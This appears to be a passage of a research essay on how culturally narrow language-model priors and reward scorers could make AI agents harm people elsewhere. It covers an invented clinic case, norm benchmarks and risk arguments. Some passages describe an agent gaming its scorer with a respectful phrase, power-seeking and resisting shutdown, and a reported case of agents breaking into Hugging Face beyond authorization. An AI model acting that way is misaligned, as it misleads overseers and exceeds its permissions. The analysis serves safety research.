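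Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, asked the same question of language models. They took 262 variables from the World Values Survey, which interviewed 94,278 people in 65 nations between 2017 and 2022, and collected 1,000 answers to each question from an OpenAI model. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis reviewing such studies, identifies the model as GPT-3.5. The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain and Germany. Its answers were furthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

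The main analysis measured how strongly the model's average answers correlated with each nation's, then compared these figures with each nation's cultural distance from the United States. That distance is a score published by Muthukrishna and colleagues in 2020, and it rises as two societies' survey answers diverge. Across the 49 nations with a score, similarity to the model fell as distance rose, with a correlation of −0.70. Similarity rose with income per head and with the UN's Human Development Index, and both correlations were stronger, at 0.85. So a nation's wealth may describe the skew at least as well as its cultural closeness to the United States does.

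The −0.70 shows how the model's answers compare with those of different nations, but it doesn't measure how well the model understands any of them. A real person who answered exactly like the average American would produce much the same slope, since their answers would also match distant nations less well. Atari and colleagues also found that the model was an outlier from every human population on some of the main dimensions of variation. WEIRD societies were its nearest neighbours, but it did not match any of them closely. A base distribution like this would keep an agent close to a pattern of conduct that no actual community has.

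#### Retests on newer models

Newer models show the same pattern as GPT-3.5. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini for users in ten countries, and scored 840 answers against the World Values Survey. The advice was more individualistic than local opinion by an average of 0.76 on the study's scale, and by 1.85 for Nigeria. For Japan it was more collectivist than local opinion, apparently because the models relied on an old stereotype. The individualistic skew was largest in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and it reversed in those about authority at work.

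Asking a model in other languages doesn't seem to solve the problem. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a multilingual model's moral judgments varied with the language but did not reproduce the differences between nations, and that they best matched opinion in WEIRD countries.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) also found the skew but gives reasons to doubt the usual explanation, that it comes from training text. The study placed models on a cultural map, which reduces a country's survey answers to two dimensions. Every model with a usable position landed in the half associated with self-expression, where Western countries tend to be. If training text were the cause, models built for other cultures should land elsewhere. Three Chinese models from the Qwen family didn't, and a model adapted for Arabic speakers did not move towards Arab values. The study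 attributes much of the result to the method, which uses ten questions in English.

That criticism applies less to *When AI Speaks*, which used dilemmas and seven languages, so the skew is probably not just a product of one short questionnaire, though its cause is less certain. All of these studies measure what a model says about values or advises people to do. They are only indirect evidence about an agent's base distribution, which concerns what the agent does when it handles a booking or a complaint.

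The models' answers are also too uniform. When *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asked models to answer as a "typical person", their answers fell in the Catholic European zone of the same map and clustered much more tightly than those of real respondents. The full title of *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) attributes the erasure of variation between cultures to post-training, the stages after a model first learns from text.

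Under the formula for the trained policy, bunching increases the reward that unusual behavior needs to compete. If 80 percent of people do A and 20 percent do B, B needs a reward advantage of 1.4β to become as likely as A. If a model of those people exaggerates the split to 97 and 3, B needs an advantage of 3.5β. This disadvantages minorities within the best-represented countries as well as people abroad.

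### Whose sense of what is similar

A "human-like" agent can also be one that groups things the way people do. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) give the example of a household robot that steals some candy and gets a penalty. The robot should conclude that it shouldn't steal anything else either, without having to try each theft. Its conclusion depends on which acts it treats as similar.

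They tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. Human raters scored how ethical each action was from 0 to 100, and the average scores became the rewards. Other raters scored how similar the actions were in each of the 1,225 possible pairs. The agent used a fixed table of similarities from one of various language models to guess the value of actions it had not tried. It trained on 25 actions for 1,000 steps, choosing from ten at a time, and was then tested on the other 25 with no further learning.

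Agents with tables closer to the human one tended to do better on the unfamiliar actions (a correlation of 0.63 with average reward) and to choose fewer bad ones (−0.69). In a control experiment, an agent with the human table chose bad actions about 38 times in 1,000 practice steps, compared with 594 times for an agent that measured similarity only by the length of the descriptions.

The raters were 400 people recruited online, half of whom made the similarity judgments. Wynn and colleagues describe them as English-speaking internet users from the United States and say they don't represent all perspectives. The material was American too, with actions such as demanding hot dogs from Chipotle and withholding a son's allowance because he wanted to go to Dairy Queen. Since both the similarities and the values came from Americans, the experiment shows that an American sense of similarity helps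 an agent learn American values.

It may not help as much elsewhere. Atari and colleagues gave their model a task that psychologists use to compare how people group things, such as choosing which two of shampoo, hair and beard belong together. People in WEIRD societies more often choose hair and beard, which are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often choose hair and shampoo, which are used together. The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

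A robot that groups acts by kind might infer from a penalty for opening a guest's bag that it shouldn't open bags. One that groups acts by relationship might infer that it shouldn't handle a guest's things, and leave the guest's phone alone as well. Both readings are equally human, but a given household will have meant only one of them. In simulations, Wynn and colleagues found that below a certain level of agreement, an agent did worse with a table of similarities than with none. Nobody has checked whether cultural differences are large enough to push agreement below that level.

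The effect may also matter less for current systems. When nine chat models played the same game by reading the past rewards and picking an action, most averaged less than one bad action per run, and human-like similarity correlated only weakly with reward (0.10). Wynn and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy for models trained so heavily on human preferences.

### Whether shared traits are enough

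Defenders of the human standard can accept all of this and still think the standard works for safety. The base only has to come from people who hardly ever do what developers want to prevent, even if it doesn't describe everyone. In Cohen and colleagues' setup, developers need to trust the humans only to avoid particular bad outcomes. Dutch, Ethiopian and Pakistani people answer surveys very differently, yet almost none of them will ever release a pathogen. A base drawn from any of these populations would therefore work about equally well for preventing that outcome.

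The arithmetic supports this reply at the extremes. Moving from one population to another can turn a 2.2β disadvantage into a 2.2β advantage for an ordinary custom, but an act with a probability of one in a billion has a disadvantage of about 20β in either population. The danger that remains at the extremes is that an agent switches behaviour after an unprecedented event, which does not depend on whose customs the base reflects.

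The reply is weaker for conduct that is ordinary in one place and gravely harmful in another. Telling a woman's relatives whom she is seeing is gossip in much of the world, but in some families it could get her killed. A base drawn from the first kind of place gives the act a fairly high probability, so neither the KL penalty nor a quantilizer's cap would do much to stop it. The people in the base avoid killing as reliably as anyone, but they have no reason to see this act as dangerous. An agent that copies them picks up the same habit and may act on it where it is dangerous.

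## What an agent does when its reward fits one culture

A base distribution that treats a dangerous disclosure as ordinary gossip would matter less if the reward penalized the disclosure. Whether it does depends on whose idea of harm went into the reward. Suppose the reward has this form:

R(a) = T(a) − λ·H₀(a)

T(a) is what action a scores on the task. H₀(a) is the harm in the action as the language model's source population sees it, and λ sets how heavily harm counts against the task. The people whom the action affects, community j, may see a different amount of harm, H_j(a). If they care about the task as much and use the same λ, the action is worth this much to them:

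V_j(a) = T(a) − λ·H_j(a)

For that community, the reward is then wrong by

R(a) − V_j(a) = λ·(H_j(a) − H₀(a)).

This difference is the reward misspecification that cultural narrowness would produce. It is zero when both populations see the same harm. It is negative when the source population is more easily shocked, as with the public showers in Wang's grid world, so the agent avoids things that nobody present would mind. It is positive when the community sees harm that the source population misses, so the agent is rewarded for hurting people.

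### Bringing a patient back to a clinic

Take an invented case with λ = 2. An agent works for a clinic that is best known for family planning, and its task is to get patients to return for follow-up visits. One patient, an unmarried woman, hasn't answered her phone. The agent can do one of three things:

- X: ring her family's landline and tell whoever answers that the clinic wants to see her.
- Y: text her a number to call, without naming the clinic.
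- Z: cancel her insulin prescription until she comes in.

| Action | T | H₀ | H_j | Reward | Value to the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Z | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The agent picks X. In the population that shaped the scorer, a brother passes the message on and thinks no more about it, so H₀ is only 0.05. In the town where the agent works, a family that learns of such a visit may beat the woman or throw her out. The community values X at −0.2 and Y at 0.7.

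People who see a safety problem can point to X. The agent understood its task and carried it out well, but it put someone in danger because its objective didn't account for that danger. Z, which would have brought in the most patients, supports people who see only a fairness problem. The agent rejects Z, and would do so with a scorer from almost any culture, because withholding insulin kills people everywhere.

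"Harm as the community sees it" is ambiguous. The woman's father may think the clinic was right to ring, and if H_j simply averaged local opinion, his approval could cancel out much of her injury. The scorer here lacks knowledge of what a phone call leads to in this town, and it could have that knowledge without sharing the father's values.

A heavier penalty on harm would not protect her, because X and Y have the same H₀ and X stays 0.2 ahead of Y whatever λ is. Local knowledge would help more. Suppose the scorer is given the agent's location, and its estimate of harm moves a fraction s of the way from H₀ to H_j. The reward for X becomes 0.9 − 1.1s, which drops below Y's 0.7 once s passes 0.18, so limited knowledge of the town is enough. The threshold is this low because the harm is large. If H_j were 0.2, s would have to exceed 0.67, but a mistake would also do less harm.

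### When stronger optimization widens the error

With a KL penalty, the agent moves towards X only gradually as β falls. Suppose the base distribution does Y 90 percent of the time, X 9 percent and Z 1 percent. The formula for the trained policy then gives these results:

| Training | Share of X | Share of Z | Average reward | Average value to the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 1% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
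| β = 0.2 | 21% | under 0.001% | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| β = 0.1 | 42% | under 0.001% | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.05 | 85% | under 0.001% | 0.87 | −0.06 |

A developer watching the average reward sees steady progress, but the community ends up worse off than if the agent had done nothing. The same training almost eliminates Z.

Differentiating the formula shows that, in general, as 1/β rises, the community's average value changes at a rate equal to the covariance of R and V_j over the actions the agent currently takes. The average error grows if R covaries positively with H_j − H₀, that is, if higher-scoring actions tend to carry more unseen harm. This is likely where intrusive methods work better, as they do at the clinic. If the two task scores were swapped, so that the discreet text brought back more patients than the phone call, the same training would make X rarer.

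The list of actions in the table is fixed, but a more capable agent may add to it. It might work out which aunt has the most influence over the patient and call her. Few people in the source population have ever considered such a call, so H₀ could be low because most have no opinion about it.

### How well models know local norms

Everyday manners offer a rough measure of how far a real scorer gets from H₀ towards H_j. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Respondents had rated the appropriateness of behaviour in 150 scenarios (15 behaviours, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, in ten situations each) on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average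 rating in each society.

The models underestimated how much societies differ. Their estimates varied between societies only 43 to 49 percent as much as the survey averages did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Averaged over the scenarios, the correlation across societies between estimates and survey averages ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

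Multiplying the two figures for each model gives a rough estimate of s. When a society differs from the average by one point, the model's estimate moves in the right direction by about 0.10 to 0.16 points, or perhaps 0.2 after allowing for noise in the survey. The clinic agent needed 0.18 to choose Y. This comparison is weak evidence, because the clinic's numbers are invented and the survey measured appropriateness, not harm. But it does show that not knowing which societies differ matters more than underestimating how much they differ. A scorer that shrank every difference by half but got the pattern right would have chosen Y easily.

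The models were also much more accurate about kissing and flirting than about talking or reading a newspaper, and generally more accurate about conduct that respondents described as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in such conduct. If so, a model might be more accurate about the family-planning clinic, where sex and reputation are involved, than about mundane matters that people rarely write about.

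On average, the models rated behaviour 0.19 to 0.64 points less acceptable than the respondents did. An agent with a scorer like this would more often be too cautious than too bold. This would make it less helpful, but the average doesn't describe the particular cases where the scorer rates behaviour as more acceptable than people do.

The study also gives some idea of what H₀ looks like when the scorer is not given a society. The researchers left out the society's name and compared each model's answers with its own estimates for the 90 named societies. The estimate for the United States was the closest match for three of the four models and the second closest for the fourth. Actual American ratings ranked only between 4th and 24th closest. The default is therefore close to a model's estimate of American views, which differs somewhat from what Americans think.

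Writing the prompt in the local language improved accuracy a little, but no model recovered the surveyed difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether prompted in English or Arabic. People in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so a scorer that infers culture from language would assign both the same culture.

The survey samples were not nationally representative, and about 70 percent of respondents were students. Comparing GPT-5's estimates for students with the students' own ratings barely improved the correlation, so the student-heavy sample probably isn't the main cause of the model's errors. The errors are minor. Misjudging whether someone may read a newspaper in a given setting leads to awkwardness at most. A public kiss can have worse consequences in some places, but the survey measured only how appropriate respondents found it.

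### Whether scorers pick the right answer

In training, a scorer chooses among answers rather than predicting a survey average. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested reward models and judge models on a task closer to that. Their benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 items covering ten cultures, labeled by language. Each item offers four answers, one of which suits the culture in question, so guessing scores 25 percent. For many items, the researchers produced the good answer by giving a language model accurate notes on the culture, and the bad ones by giving other models notes on a different culture.

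The best scorer, a large Qwen model acting as a judge, chose correctly 76.5 percent of the time, and the best purpose-trained reward model did so 73.0 percent of the time. Some of their errors may be on answers that people also disagree about. Three people who checked a sample agreed 72 percent of the time on whether the supposedly good answers were appropriate, and 81 percent of the time on whether the bad ones were wrong.

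The Qwen judge did best on German items (83.4 percent) and worst on Arabic ones (69.9), but its second-worst result was for English (71.5), so Western bias alone doesn't explain the scores by culture. Part of the pattern may come from the test's Arabic, English and Spanish sections, which contain twice as many questions about values as the others. Scorers found those questions the hardest. They did best on items labelled "safety", which are prompts from datasets of toxic language. A high score on these items means that a scorer can recognize abusive text in Thai or Russian, but it doesn't show whether the scorer would stop the phone call to the patient's family.

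#### What the scorers respond to

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to know why scorers prefer the answers they do. They took 100 items each from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish sections and altered the good answers in four ways. One example begins as a Chinese passage about how Chinese people value collectivism and family ties. The researchers

- changed the substance, so that the passage praised individualism and personal space;
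- removed the label, so that "Chinese people" became "people";
- changed the language, from Chinese to Spanish;
- reworded the passage without changing its meaning.

Only the change in substance should affect the score much. This was true for three of the ten scorers tested, all among the stronger ones. The other seven scorers' results changed more with the label, language or wording than with the content.

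An agent can exploit a scorer like that. At the clinic, it could call the family, name the clinic and add that it was calling "in keeping with local custom". The phrase would raise the score without reducing the danger to the woman. This is ordinary reward hacking, and more training would make it worse, because a respectful phrase is easier to produce than respectful conduct. Better scorers seem less vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem in some judge models by training them to write out local criteria before deciding.

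#### Whether the scorer's skill reaches the agent

Ryan and colleagues found that a reward model's ranking of countries did not carry over to the chat model trained with it. CARB found a closer link between reward models and the models trained with them. It used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model on a multilingual mixture of prompts, with β at 0.05, and then tested the trained models on questions about different cultures. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60 percent of the variation in the trained models' performance, while their scores on a general multilingual benchmark for reward models explained less than 10 percent.

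They also used 20 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from four language models. The rank correlation between a reward model's CARB score and the quality of the chosen answers ranged from 0.34 to 0.83, depending on the language model and the test.

The difference may come from the training prompts, since prompts in many languages give a scorer plenty of chances to reward or penalize culturally specific answers. A scorer's weakness can therefore reach the agent, as the clinic example assumes. But the evidence covers only written answers to questions, which GPT-4o graded in two of the three tests. None of these models did anything that could hurt someone. The mistakes in CARB concern customs, idioms and opinions, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much they would matter.

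### Norms for people and norms for machines

So far, H₀ and H_j have depended only on what the agent does, but they may also depend on what kind of agent it is. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates norms that hold between people from norms that people expect an AI to follow when they talk to it. In Singapore, for example, one should address the eldest person in a household politely. An AI needs to know this when it drafts a speech for a family dinner, but the norm applies to the people at the dinner, not to the AI. A Canadian norm against raising someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited also applies to the AI's own conversations.

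This complicates the case for a human prior. The prior comes largely from text in which people judge other people, so even if it matched local opinion of human conduct perfectly, it could be wrong about how people would judge a machine doing the same thing. A family might forgive a nurse for calling about a missed appointment but be outraged by an automated call, or they might find the automated call less embarrassing. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that expectations of AI vary between cultures, and point out that existing datasets focus mainly on norms between people.

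To show how the distinction could be used in testing, they generated 40 prompts for each norm in an existing collection. Some prompts were designed to lead the model to violate the norm, some required the model to follow the norm without stating it, and some were unrelated to it. Half of the prompts named the country. One judge model then identified the norms relevant to each prompt, and another checked whether the answer violated them.

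| Model | Norms between people: country unnamed / named | Norms for an AI: country unnamed / named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% / 16% | 23% / 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% / 15% | 11% / 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% / 7% | 5% / 6% |

Naming the country helped Gemini follow norms between people but made little difference elsewhere, and Claude violated norms slightly more often. All three models violated norms less often for countries such as the United States, Britain and Sweden than for China or South Korea. The differences between models are as striking as those between countries, which suggests that much depends on how a developer trains a model.

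Cheng and colleagues present this as a demonstration, and no human experts checked the judge models' verdicts. The test also omits the feature most useful for judging how serious a violation is, which is whether people follow the norm because of law or only because others expect it. Their classification includes this feature, but testing it would need a legal assessment. The violation rates therefore count a breach of the law, which can lead to arrest, the same as a late arrival at a party, which usually leads to an apology. The sample norms printed in the paper are all informal.

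### Agents on shopping sites and forums

An agent that acts on a website is closer to the clinic case than a chat model is. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) tested such agents on a simulated online shop and discussion forum. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and had not been trained on these tasks with a language-model reward. Each received instructions, a text version of the web page and a request.

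The benchmark, CASA, covers 17 countries. GPT-4o wrote requests in which the user unwittingly breaks a local norm. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus filtered the requests, the researchers checked them against search results, and three native speakers from each country reviewed the norms. This left 618 requests, all in English. In one, the user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like "attending a funeral".

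A good agent would mention the problem before buying. With their original instructions, the agents mentioned it for between 2.5 and 12 percent of shopping requests and between 1 and 9 percent of forum requests. In an ordinary chat, the same models mentioned it for 8 to 22 percent of shopping requests and 41 to 57 percent of forum requests. For forum requests, GPT-4o mentioned the problem 57 percent of the time in chat but only 8 percent of the time as an agent. Only GPT-4o-mini did slightly better as an agent than in chat, and only on shopping requests.

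GPT-4o could often state the cultural norm in chat but seldom applied it when it had a task to finish. Qiu and colleagues suspect that agents pick out the keywords they need for the task and ignore the rest. A developer who measured cultural knowledge in chat would have overestimated how carefully these agents behaved.

Instructions closed only part of the gap. The researchers told the agents that a request might be impossible because it broke a cultural norm, and gave them two worked examples. GPT-4 then mentioned the problem for 32 percent of shopping requests and 53 percent of forum requests, up from 5 and 6 percent. But its helpfulness on acceptable shopping requests fell from 91 to 72 percent, so some of the new caution was misplaced.

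#### Misleading pages

The researchers also built 622 web pages that steered the agent towards a violation. A shop might stock only clocks, or forum commenters might insist that a taboo was a myth. With the original instructions, the four models tested chose an offending product in 25 to 46 percent of cases and relied on an offending comment in 15 to 57 percent. GPT-4o had the highest rate on both. With the extra instructions that had made GPT-4 more alert to bad requests, its violation rate rose from 35 to 40 percent in the shop and from 43 to 52 percent on the forum.

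In one forum case, the user had heard that Chinese people avoid giving clocks and wanted an alternative. GPT-4 read comments saying that clocks were fine and suggested a clock with a personal message, even though the user was right about the norm.

These rates are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o succeeded on less than 10 percent of ordinary tasks from the same kinds of site, so the agents performed poorly in general. GPT-4o also graded the agents, and the researchers checked its grades against human grades on only ten cases per measure. The more recent everyday-norms study shows that newer models still misjudge how societies differ, but it did not test them as browser agents.

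#### Offence and injury

The harms in CASA's published examples are offence and embarrassment. Besides the clocks, GPT-4o chose a monk's robe for someone to wear to a party in Thailand, where such robes are sacred. None of the examples involves serious or irreversible harm, although the prompt used to generate the requests called for norm violations that would cause "severe cultural or social safety issues". This may reflect how GPT-4o classifies severity. An agent also has few ways to hurt anyone in a shop or a forum, and would have more if it handled medical records, debts or family disputes.

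The evidence therefore supports the first part of the case against X better than the last. Scorers do misjudge what other societies accept, and their judgment can affect the models they train. But these studies have not recorded a case where H_j was high because someone would be beaten, jailed or killed, and their methods are unlikely to detect one. Qiu and colleagues give the example of wine as a gift in Iran, where alcohol is illegal and the recipient could face punishment. CASA scores each violation as 1 or 0, so it gives this gift the same score as a clock given in Shanghai.

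## The argument that catastrophic risk does not depend on culture

When people who see only a fairness problem talk about safety, they mean catastrophes, not cases like the clock for a new mother or the monk's robe at a party. They expect culture to make no difference to catastrophes, just as it made no difference in the case of the cancelled insulin prescription.

This view has four separate arguments behind it, and any of them could fail without the others:

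- Nearly everyone rejects the outcomes in question.
- Getting an AI to do what its operator wants is a technical problem, whatever the operator wants.
- Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power.
- Nobody can yet put chosen goals into an AI, so it doesn't matter whose goals they would be.

### Agreement about the worst outcomes

The broadest evidence of moral agreement comes from anthropology. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographies of 60 societies around the world for remarks on seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. They found 962 observations of how a society judged such behaviour, and in 961 the society judged it good. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who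 according to one ethnographer admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other passages showed that the Chuuk valued respect for property.

This result is less striking than it sounds. The coders counted any mention of "property rights" as approval, and they found evidence on only 4.4 of the seven behaviours in the average society. The categories are broad. Helping one's family includes avenging a relative's death, and helping one's group includes going to war to defend it. Respecting property means not stealing "from your group at least". Curry and colleagues also cite an earlier dataset in which 90 of 168 societies considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate. So people everywhere may approve of the same kinds of behaviour but still disagree about whom it is acceptable to kill.

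People in different countries also tend to agree about particular offences. The supplement to Curry and colleagues' paper lists an older survey in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia. The survey found general agreement on how far society should tolerate various antisocial acts and how much official punishment they deserve.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes the ETHICS dataset, which helped train the scorers of some text-game agents. The researchers collected judgments from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, then checked some of the labels with people in India. On short items about everyday right and wrong, the Indian majority matched the original label 93.9 percent of the time. However, the researchers had already discarded scenarios that their annotators disagreed about, and had avoided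 divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The figure shows that cases that are clear to North American and British annotators are usually clear in India too, but it does not measure how often the two populations would agree on unfiltered cases.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website to ask visitors whom a driverless car should spare when it couldn't avoid killing someone. It collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences overall were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

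Countries differed mainly in how much weight they gave to each preference. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their answers. The group that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia had a much weaker preference for saving the young than the other groups. A group of mostly Latin American countries had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets and a stronger one for saving women and the physically fit. People in individualistic countries cared more about saving the greater number.

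The visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. The website also forced them to choose between two groups of victims. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran studies with a different format and concluded that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally came from the forced choice. The format could therefore also explain some of the disagreement between countries. Gabriel and Ghazavi also caution, based on the experiment, that people can widely endorse a view that is hard to justify, such as giving more weight to high-status lives.

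None of these studies included questions about a pandemic or the loss of human control. Expecting people across cultures to agree about these outcomes is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because if most people would save five strangers rather than one, few will welcome the death of millions.

#### Whether shared verdicts are enough

People can agree on a verdict for different reasons, and then disagree about a new case in which those reasons support different verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models for a verdict on each of 500 items from ETHICS, and for many items also asked which moral considerations supported it. The three strongest models matched the majority verdict 88 to 89 percent of the time. But when a person and a model explained why an everyday act was wrong, both had picked only about 35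 percent of the considerations that either had picked.

Machidon and colleagues treat this as a warning about models, but two people had only 42 percent in common on the same measure. People seem able to agree about what is right and wrong while disagreeing a good deal about why. They should agree most reliably about outcomes that are bad on every ground. People concerned with harm, with broken promises or with justice all have reason to oppose a plague, though they might disagree about the phone call to the patient's family. The study compared people with models, not with people from other cultures, so it can't show how much reasons vary between countries.

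In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller accepts that people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault and assault as worse than theft. But he worries that powerful AI could aggravate conflicts between families, companies, nations and religions, and he considers these conflicts dangerous in themselves. He adds that some groups, including certain anti-natalists and eco-extremists, favour human extinction and would consider an AI that pursued it well aligned.

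Curry and colleagues' categories support Miller's argument. If nearly every society praises those who fight for their own side, two societies can go to war because of a norm they fully share. Consensus also offers limited protection when a single willing group could cause a disaster.

But neither point shows that a culturally narrow reward adds to the danger. Suppose two hostile states each had agents whose rewards captured their own people's values perfectly. The agents would serve their own sides better, and a war between them might be worse. Miller shows that agreement about outcomes doesn't prevent catastrophe, which is a problem for the argument from consensus. But a reward that drew on more cultures would reduce this danger only if it also made agents less willing to harm outsiders.

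### Doing what the operator wants

Alignment researchers often set aside the question of which values are right and aim for intent alignment, which means building an AI that tries to do whatever its operator wants. The idea is closely associated with Paul Christiano, whose 2018 post *Clarifying "AI alignment"* Gabriel and Ghazavi cite when they describe how an agent's goal can drift away from its operator's intention. An agent that deceives its operator or resists correction is not intent-aligned, wherever the operator lives, so the problem of building an intent-aligned AI looks the same everywhere.

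The argument fails in the clinic example. Suppose the agent's operator is a local manager who asked it to bring patients back and would be horrified to learn that it had phoned an unmarried woman's family. The agent has then failed to do what the manager wanted, and cultural narrowness caused this failure of intent alignment. The manager left something out of her instruction because anyone in town would have known it, and the language-model reward that was supposed to fill the gap came from people who didn't.

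Now suppose the operator is a foreign company that knows as little about the town as the scorer does. It wants patients back by any ordinary means, and considers a phone call ordinary. The agent does exactly what its operator wants, but the woman is in just as much danger. Intent alignment does not guarantee the safety of people who are affected by an agent but don't give it orders.

What an instruction implies varies from place to place much more than the wish not to be deceived does. Gabriel and Ghazavi show how questions of value also return when engineers choose a method:

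- An engineer who programs a moral theory has to pick one. Many have picked versions of utilitarianism, partly because it seems to suit software that maximizes a number.
- An engineer who has the agent learn from human behaviour has to decide whose behaviour it will learn from, and how to justify the choice.

They don't rule out working on the technical part alone, and they allow that alignment with intentions may be a step toward something better. But they point out that most of this research deals with one person and one agent, and that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed or unethical.

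In a higher-stakes example from Miller, an AI advises an American platoon near enemy forces and several thousand civilians. The Pentagon's buyers want victory with few avoidable casualties, the lieutenant has a career to think about, and the soldiers want to get home. The AI can't do what all of them want, and the civilians may have no say. One reader replied to Miller that he was content for such systems to follow their buyers for now. He worried more about an AI that a laboratory builds without any buyer in mind and that then shapes the whole future.

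The argument from intent alignment therefore holds for part of the problem. Researchers can study how to stop an agent from lying to its operator without settling any cultural question, but they can't train it to act on what the operator left unsaid unless the scorer can recognize what people where the operator lives leave unsaid.

### Power as a means to almost any end

The argument from power-seeking depends less on what people want. Gabriel and Ghazavi trace it to two theses in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent of any level of intelligence could have any goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell also defends, very capable agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things as means to those goals. An agent can't achieve much if someone switches it off, and money,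 computing power and knowledge are useful for nearly any goal.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts illustrates the resulting conflict with an example quoted in the group's *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024). One person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes could satisfy both, but if energy is scarce, each has a reason to take it from the other.

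In the reward R(a) = T(a) − λ·H₀(a), the incentive to acquire resources does not depend on culture, but the penalty for taking them may. Extra money or computing power raises the task score T for almost any task, whoever supplied the values. Only the harm penalty discourages the agent from taking them, and it depends on whether the source population thinks it is wrong to take what nobody has offered. Curry and colleagues found approval of respect for property in more of the societies they studied than approval of bravery, deference or fairness. This suggests that a scorer from almost anywhere would penalize plain theft, although people may disagree about whether an agent steals when it uses a computer that its owner left unprotected.

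A recent failure fits this argument. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July, apparently in large part to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents went far beyond what anyone had authorized, and culture had no reported role in the failure.

The theory is limited to agents that pursue a definite objective, and Grace claims only that *many* goals give such agents an interest in controlling everything. For example, an agent that has to book ten appointments and has a 99 percent chance of success can gain at most one percentage point by seizing more resources. If complete success is worth 1, a penalty of just over 0.01 is enough to deter it. An agent that has to book as many appointments as possible always has more to gain, so a fixed penalty may not deter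 it. The incentive therefore depends on whether the goal has a point at which the agent has done enough, and a developer in any country can write either kind of goal.

Russell's proposed remedy is also largely independent of culture. He would make the agent uncertain about its true objective, so that it has a reason to consult people and let them switch it off. Cultures may differ over who has the authority to switch an agent off, but in all of them it matters that the agent lets someone do it. There is therefore a strong case that the danger of agents seeking power does not depend on culture.

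### Whether anyone can choose an AI's goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at almost everything), go further. In *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that humanity can't get any particular goals into an AI, so disagreement about which goals would be best is "moot" at present. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it, and note that most people agree that destroying all life would be bad.

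Joe Carlsmith (2024), in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, quotes Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that goals are hard to instil. When an agent has a false belief, its predictions fail and those failures correct the belief, but nothing comparable corrects a goal. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in every case the developers test, but different behaviour in other cases.

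If this argument is right, it also undercuts the hope that the human prior makes agents safe. Yudkowsky and Soares don't state this conclusion, but it follows from their premise. If training can't give an agent a chosen goal, it can't make the agent care about human common sense either, whether that common sense comes from one culture or many. Someone who dismisses cultural narrowness on these grounds therefore can't also count on inherited human judgment to protect against catastrophe.

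The evidence from current systems doesn't settle whether the premise is true. Rewards clearly change what agents do, as they did in the text games, but the tests covered situations much like those in training. Yudkowsky's claim is about what an agent would pursue once it was too powerful for anyone to correct.

This distinction also limits what he and Soares can call moot. The clinic's agent can hurt the patient without any deep or lasting goal, as long as it has learned that phone calls score well. Even if nobody can choose the goals of a superintelligence, developers influence whether today's agents make such calls, so it matters whose judgment the developers use.

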